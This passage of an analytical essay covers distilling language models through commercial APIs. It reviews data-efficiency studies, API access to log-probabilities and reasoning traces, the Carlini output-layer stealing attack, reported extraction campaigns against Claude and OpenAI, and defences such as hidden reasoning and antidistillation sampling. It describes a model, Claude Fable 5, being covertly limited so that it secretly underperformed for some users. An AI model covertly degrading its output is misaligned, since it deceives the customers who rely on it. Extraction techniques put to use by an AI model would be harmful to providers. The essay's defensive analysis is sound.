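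The paraphrasing experiment tests whether the details of the teacher's log-probabilities matter. A second model, of the same kind as the student, rewrote the teacher's responses, so the student's training text no longer followed the teacher's distribution over next tokens. If the finer details of that distribution mattered much, the student should have done worse. Its MATH-500 scores with three strengths of paraphrasing were 66.0, 63.4 and 69.4, which is about the variation expected by chance on 500 problems. Perhaps the rewriting also helped a little by bringing the text closer to the student's own style, as it did for Ishmam and Marino's web agents. Still, the student seems to have learned mathematics from the content of the solutions and hardly at all from the teacher's choice of words.

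Jiang's student had no access to probabilities, even with unaltered responses. The 67.8% is therefore what a copier can still get after the provider switches off log-probabilities, and the experiment measures what the provider gains by also withholding or spoiling text.

### How a thousand examples can be enough

DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, but two groups soon got a large part of the same improvement with about a thousand. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 reasoning traces from a Gemini model and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same model on 817 problems with solutions from R1, other models and people, chosen for clear structure and frequent checking. The table compares these students with others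 based on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models:

| Training text | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 or 26.7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, random traces | 1,000 | 36.7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, selected traces | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, all traces | 59,000 | 53.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, selected solutions | 817 | 57.1 |
| OpenThoughts, traces from R1 | 114,000 | 50.2 |
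| NuminaMath, shorter worked solutions | 100,000 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek, samples from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 |

The two scores in the first row are for the same untrained model, which the two groups tested differently, so differences of a few points between studies mean little. The scores after training on 1,000 and 59,000 of the Gemini traces differ by one problem, which is worth 3.3 points.

OpenThoughts is an open collection of reasoning data. Its third version supplied the text for Thinking Machines' extrapolation.

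Both groups conclude that their examples taught the model very little mathematics. They think Qwen2.5 had already learned it in pretraining, and the examples only prompted it to reason at length and check its work. Three results support this reading. First, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024. The main difference was Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. Second, only 53.6% of the selected Gemini traces ended in a correct answer. A student could hardly learn much mathematics from solutions that are wrong almost half the time, though it can learn from them how to approach a hard problem. Third, DeepSeek reached 47.0% using reinforcement learning on a similar base model without a teacher, close to what 1,000 traces achieved.

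But text can provide more than the ability that a thousand examples draw out. DeepSeek's student scored 15 points higher than the best of the small-data students. The additional examples may not explain the whole gap, because the student's teacher was also stronger than Gemini Flash Thinking, which scored 60.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's result.

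The small datasets also took more work than their size suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues used trace length as a sign of difficulty, so they had to generate all 59,000 traces before choosing among them. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and had several models attempt them to find the hard ones.

Some students already show whatever ability ordinary traces could bring out. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of six sizes on solutions to the MATH problems and compared them with the same models before distillation. In most cases distillation made them worse at mathematics, though it usually helped on reasoning puzzles chosen because the teachers were far ahead of the students. Many earlier studies compared distilled students only with each other, so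 they couldn't have shown this harm. Jiang's student was one of these Qwen2.5 models and trained partly on MATH problems, so even the unaltered responses may have taught it little mathematics or made it worse at the subject.

If small datasets mostly draw out existing skills, their success isn't good evidence that text transfers knowledge efficiently. This hardly matters to a copier who can start from a capable open model, unless the copier wants a skill that open models don't yet have. In that case, the copier's situation is closer to that of the 2023 clones, and the copier will probably need far more text.

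### A comparison that nobody made, and the nearest substitute

None of these projects trained a second student on the same text with the teacher's probabilities, so their results show that text is enough for large gains, but not whether probabilities would have added more. DeepSeek owned R1 and could have saved its logits. Its choice of text isn't evidence that the logits were useless, because the Qwen and Llama students split text into different tokens from R1, which rules out the standard soft loss.

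The scores give some idea of how much soft targets could have added. The 32-billion-parameter student was 7 points behind R1 on AIME 2024, so any other training signal from R1 could have added at most 7 points unless the student overtook its teacher. The smallest student was 51 points behind. Much of that gap must come from its size, and we can't tell how much better it would have used its limited capacity if trained on soft targets.

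Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, come closer to measuring the contribution of probabilities. They distilled gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a different tokenizer. Some of their improvements need only text, while one uses the log-probability of each token the teacher wrote:

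| Mathematics traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at temperature 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at temperature 1 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 at temperature 1 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| 50,000 at temperature 1, chosen with log-probabilities | 85.0 | 79.2 |

Text sampled at the lower temperature leaves out many of the teacher's alternatives, so the student predicted it more easily but learned less from it. Training on this text first and then on the more varied, higher-temperature text worked better than using either alone. Customers can do the same through any API that lets them set the temperature.

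To choose traces for the last row, Yan and colleagues calculated the likelihood that the teacher and the untrained student each assigned to every sentence, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For example, if the teacher gives a sentence's three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the means are 0.87 and 0.39, so the teacher is much more likely than the student to write that sentence. They favoured traces with many such sentences because these were more common in correct answers from students they had already trained. Averaging over a sentence also means that the two models don't need to divide text into the same tokens.

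The log-probabilities were used only to select the student's training text, not in the loss, and 50,000 traces chosen this way did about as well as 100,000 random ones, or slightly better. Li, Yang and colleagues found that including probabilities in the targets for school mathematics reduced the data needed by a similar factor. Part of the gain from selection may come from picking text to which the student assigns low probability, which can be done without the teacher's probabilities. With a different teacher and 25,000 traces, selection raised the AIME 2024 score by 3.5 points but the 2025 score by only 0.6.

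The final model trained on 448,000 examples and scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. It outperformed all of DeepSeek's original distilled students at mathematics, including one with 70 billion parameters, although it started from a much newer base model. Yan and colleagues used their selection method throughout, so this isn't strictly a result from text alone.

A copier who lacks the log-probabilities needed to select traces could compensate by buying the other 50,000. At 10,000 tokens each and Muse Glimmer's price of $1.10 per million output tokens, they would cost $550.

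## What commercial APIs return and what extraction campaigns have taken

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, its API returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position, up to a limit that OpenAI later lowered to five. It could also score text that the customer supplied. Someone copying a model would want both functions for distillation with probabilities, but many commercial models now come with neither.

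### How access has changed since GPT-3

OpenAI's chat API returned only text when it launched in March 2023. That December, OpenAI added log-probabilities, but only for generated text, at first for up to five tokens per position and later for up to 20. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the log-probabilities and the reasoning trace. It cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the trace.

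By 2025 the leading providers had settled on different combinations, according to their documentation that year:

| Provider | Log-probabilities for generated text | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 tokens per position from chat models, none from reasoning models | Summary |
| Google | Up to 20 tokens per position from some Gemini models | Summary |
| Anthropic | None | Full for Claude Sonnet 3.7, summary for Claude 4 models |
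| DeepSeek | Up to 20 tokens per position from its chat model, none from its reasoning model | Full |

None of the four returned log-probabilities for customer-supplied text through its chat interface, which ruled out the form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher only scores what the student writes. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave customers the whole reasoning trace without log-probabilities, while OpenAI's chat models gave log-probabilities but produced no trace. DeepSeek's output is probably much more useful to someone copying mathematical ability.

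Anthropic has since tightened access to reasoning. Under its older rules, customers who needed a Claude 4 model's full trace could ask the sales team, and everyone else received a summary written by a different model. Anthropic no longer provides raw reasoning to anyone, according to its current documentation, and many models omit even the summary by default. Customers still pay for all the hidden tokens. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a page for developers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists "preventing misuse" as a purpose of the summaries.

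### The attack behind the 2024 restrictions

Providers did restrict log-probabilities in 2024, but they were responding to a different threat from distillation. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that a customer could use log-probabilities to recover a model's output layer. This is the fixed matrix $W$ that turns the hidden state $h$ into logits:

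$$z = Wh$$

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens. Every list of four logits is then a weighted sum of the same two columns of the output matrix $W$, so once a customer has two independent lists, every further list is a combination of those two. From this the customer can work out the size of the hidden state and recover $W$, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The same method works with thousands of columns if the customer collects enough lists of logits.

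Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layers of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. OpenAI, for example, limited how customers could combine log-probabilities with another setting.

This attack recovers some of a model's actual parameters, which distillation never does, but too few to run a copy of the model. In a model with Muse Glimmer's dimensions, the output layer has 6,656 × 202,048 entries, or about 1.3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters. Distillation produces a working model and needs only ordinary responses. OpenAI could block the attack and still return log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which hold most of what a student would learn from the full distribution. The 2024 restrictions are therefore poor evidence that providers considered log-probabilities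 important for imitation.

### The recorded campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of large-scale copying. In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's response. In September Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accused seven companies, including the original three, and gave much larger counts for some of them:

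| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
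| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its six distilled students on 800,000 samples from R1. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba made almost 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, so it could have collected that many samples in about seven hours.

But not every exchange became a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its requests to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' output, and saved at least part of the traffic. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering work. The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from resellers, so much of what it had wouldn't show up as requests from SenseTime.

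OpenAI described a smaller campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company noticed low-level activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had risen to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. The 24 and 25 July counts average four prompts per user, so this was either an early stage of something larger or an operation that OpenAI caught quickly.

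The US government made the broadest accusation. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and say the campaigns have taken billions of tokens since late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns.

### How strong the attributions are

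All these attributions come from the companies that were copied or from their government. Anthropic expresses high confidence and lists the kinds of evidence it used, such as network addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. It also competes with the accused companies in selling models, and its February post presents the campaigns as a further reason for export controls it already supported. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, but CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for this.

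The dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch, but some of the details must be wrong or loosely worded.

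DeepSeek denied an earlier accusation of this kind in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company wrote that it had not deliberately trained on text from OpenAI's models, although web pages in its pretraining data contained some. That denial predates the 2026 accusations and doesn't cover Claude. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's claim, but its article includes no reply.

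The record is more reliable about what the copiers took than about who they were, because the providers are in a good position to know what their own systems sent out, even if some attributions are wrong.

### What the copiers took

The extraction campaigns sought text, above all reasoning. In February Anthropic listed the targets as agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. By September, four of the campaigns it described had dedicated systems for collecting Claude's reasoning traces. The July campaign against OpenAI also sought reasoning that the company hides from customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts the extraction of reasoning among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

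According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved whole conversations and coding sessions between its own models and their users, then ran them through Claude to generate training data. This gave it examples of Claude's behaviour in situations that real users had created. That variety is hard to get by inventing prompts, and token probabilities can't replace it.

Some campaigns also used Claude to grade answers. DeepSeek used its rubric-based scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, Zhipu used it to judge outputs from Zhipu's models, and Xiaomi used it to rate the quality of certain answers. This resembles the rubric grading that Hong, Wang and colleagues tested. Someone copying a model has less need for token-level scores if they can buy such grades.

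Anthropic doesn't mention log-probabilities in either of its accounts. The capabilities and kinds of data that NSA, CISA and FBI list for DeepSeek and Moonshot range from reasoning and software engineering to creative writing, and don't include log-probabilities either.

Claude's API didn't offer log-probabilities, so the fact that a campaign against Claude collected none doesn't show that the copiers didn't want them. The advisory is slightly more informative, because probabilities were available for two of the models it lists for Moonshot. GPT-4o's API returned up to 20 per position, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model whose full logits anyone can compute. If Moonshot used either source, the agencies either didn't know or didn't consider it worth listing.

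The effort companies put into getting text from Claude is stronger evidence. They could have run gpt-oss on their own computers and obtained every logit, but they apparently went to great trouble to get Claude's text instead. They seem to have preferred text from a better teacher to complete probabilities from a weaker one. Copiers actually face this choice, rather than one between text and probabilities from the same teacher.

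### Finding the accounts

Providers first try to detect copiers by their behaviour. Anthropic looks for irregular activity across many accounts and tries to trace it to an organisation, so that it can act against the whole campaign. It may also ask customers it suspects to verify their identity. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group.

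Detection has become faster since then. Xu (许超), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's later measures, reports that tens of thousands of accounts were banned and that some lasted less than two hours. Detection works whatever the copier is after, including log-probabilities if a provider offers them. It also costs the provider money, because copiers pay for their tokens. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens.

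### Hiding and guarding the reasoning

The largest reported effect comes from protecting reasoning. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives early evidence that Anthropic's new methods reduced the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Xu describes the main methods as stricter rules about who can reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning and in what context, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and higher costs for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic first applied the reuse rules, called preserved thinking, only to new API accounts, and has since extended them to all API accounts for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

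Anthropic also measured how much the protected reasoning helps a copier. A student trained on complete traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A student trained on summarised traces still solved 71.8%. This 8.6-point gap is smaller than the 15 to 21 points that Boizard and colleagues found for most students in mathematics, perhaps because code and tool calls show much of the method even when the reasoning is hidden.

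A 90 to 99% reduction in data therefore does not imply an equal reduction in what the student learns. Thinking Machines extrapolated that five times as much text would raise the AIME score by 10 points. On that trend, losing 90% of the text would lower the score by about 14 points. The largest campaigns would also still have collected a lot of data. After a 99% reduction, the one attributed to Alibaba would have collected 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of samples used to train DeepSeek's distilled students. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

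OpenAI describes its similar approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026). O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI's own test attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that students trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

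Someone copying a model rarely stops after supervised fine-tuning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

### Altering the responses

A provider can also keep returning text but make it less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. However, the provider may suspect the wrong customer. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a million honest requests would produce about 1,000 altered responses, and the customers who received them wouldn't know they had been altered.

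When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes accusations of secret sabotage, and Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within days. Flagged requests now go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the customer can see the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had handled requests it classified as distillation this way from the start, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

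Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, propose altering every response a little, so the provider doesn't have to identify copiers. The provider keeps a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in for the copier's student. For each possible next token $v$, it estimates $\Delta(v)$, the amount by which training on that token would worsen the proxy at some task. It then samples from

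$$p'(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p(v)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. If $T$ is 1 and $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for "sofa" and 0 for the other words in the cat example, the probability of "sofa" rises from 0.24 to 0.47, level with "mat". The estimate needs only two extra passes through the proxy per token. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the altered text left a student worse than it had been before distillation, while the teacher's own accuracy stayed at 70%. Raising the temperature until the text was equally harmful cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider doesn't need to know exactly what the copier is training. But honest customers receive the altered text too, and they pay for any loss in accuracy. A provider that used the method would also have to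 withhold its original log-probabilities, since they would show the student the distribution that the method is meant to hide.

Cruder alterations, such as the wrong answers in Jiang's experiments, seem to do little.

### What honest customers lose

Log-probabilities have uses that have nothing to do with copying. Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether messages are spam. If the API returns the probability of "yes" as the first token, one request per message gives both a decision and a measure of how certain it is, and the company can send the uncertain cases to a person. Without log-probabilities, it has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. To estimate a probability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03 takes

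$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} = 100$$

requests. For a million messages, that means 100 million requests instead of one million. The company could instead ask the model to state its confidence in words, which is cheap, but then it has to check how far it can trust those statements.

Researchers lose more when an API doesn't score supplied text. Many benchmarks test a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to several fixed answers, and measuring perplexity requires the probability of every token in a passage. They can still do this work on open models, but they then learn about those models, not the ones most people use.

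Log-probabilities also let customers check whether a provider has changed a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes a test that detects small changes from the log-probabilities of single-token responses, which costs far less than comparing long answers. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 gives customers a reason to want such a test.

The loss is smaller for reasoning models, because the hidden trace usually determines the answer before the model writes it. A "yes" can have a probability close to 1 even if another trace could easily have led to "no", so repeated sampling would be a better guide to the model's uncertainty.

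Honest customers need far fewer log-probabilities than people copying the model do. A company filtering spam wants a few log-probabilities for one token per message, while someone copying the model wants them for every token of long responses. A provider could support most classification and calibration work by returning log-probabilities only for short outputs.

Hiding reasoning has its own drawbacks, and they affect many of the provider's best customers. O'Shei argues that developers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong, before it does something destructive. Preserved thinking also required some developers to change their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, including the few that they block by mistake. But hiding reasoning at least deprives copiers of something valuable,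 and it is much less clear that hiding log-probabilities does.

### What the lag of open models can show

Open models have stayed close to the best closed ones even though the leading APIs gave their customers mostly text. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on a set of benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These short lags alone don't show that text is enough or that withholding log-probabilities achieves nothing.

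The argument has a gap at each step. Chinese developers have other ways to keep up, such as training with reinforcement learning and publishing original methods. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also lists smuggled chips and remote access to foreign hardware among the ways they compensate for export controls. Nobody knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. If distillation contributed little, the lag would be short whether or not APIs returned log-probabilities.

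The campaigns also obtained reasoning that providers meant to hide, so the lag doesn't show how well a copier could do with only the text that an API is supposed to return. The lag also depends on when companies release their models, and leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

Most importantly, there is no comparison group of copiers who had log-probabilities from the same teachers, so the record can't show how much time or money log-probabilities would have saved. They might have cut the lag from three months to two, or let the companies reach the same point with fewer exchanges and a smaller chance of detection. The record does rule out the strong claim that a developer needs log-probabilities from the leading closed models to stay within a few months of those models.
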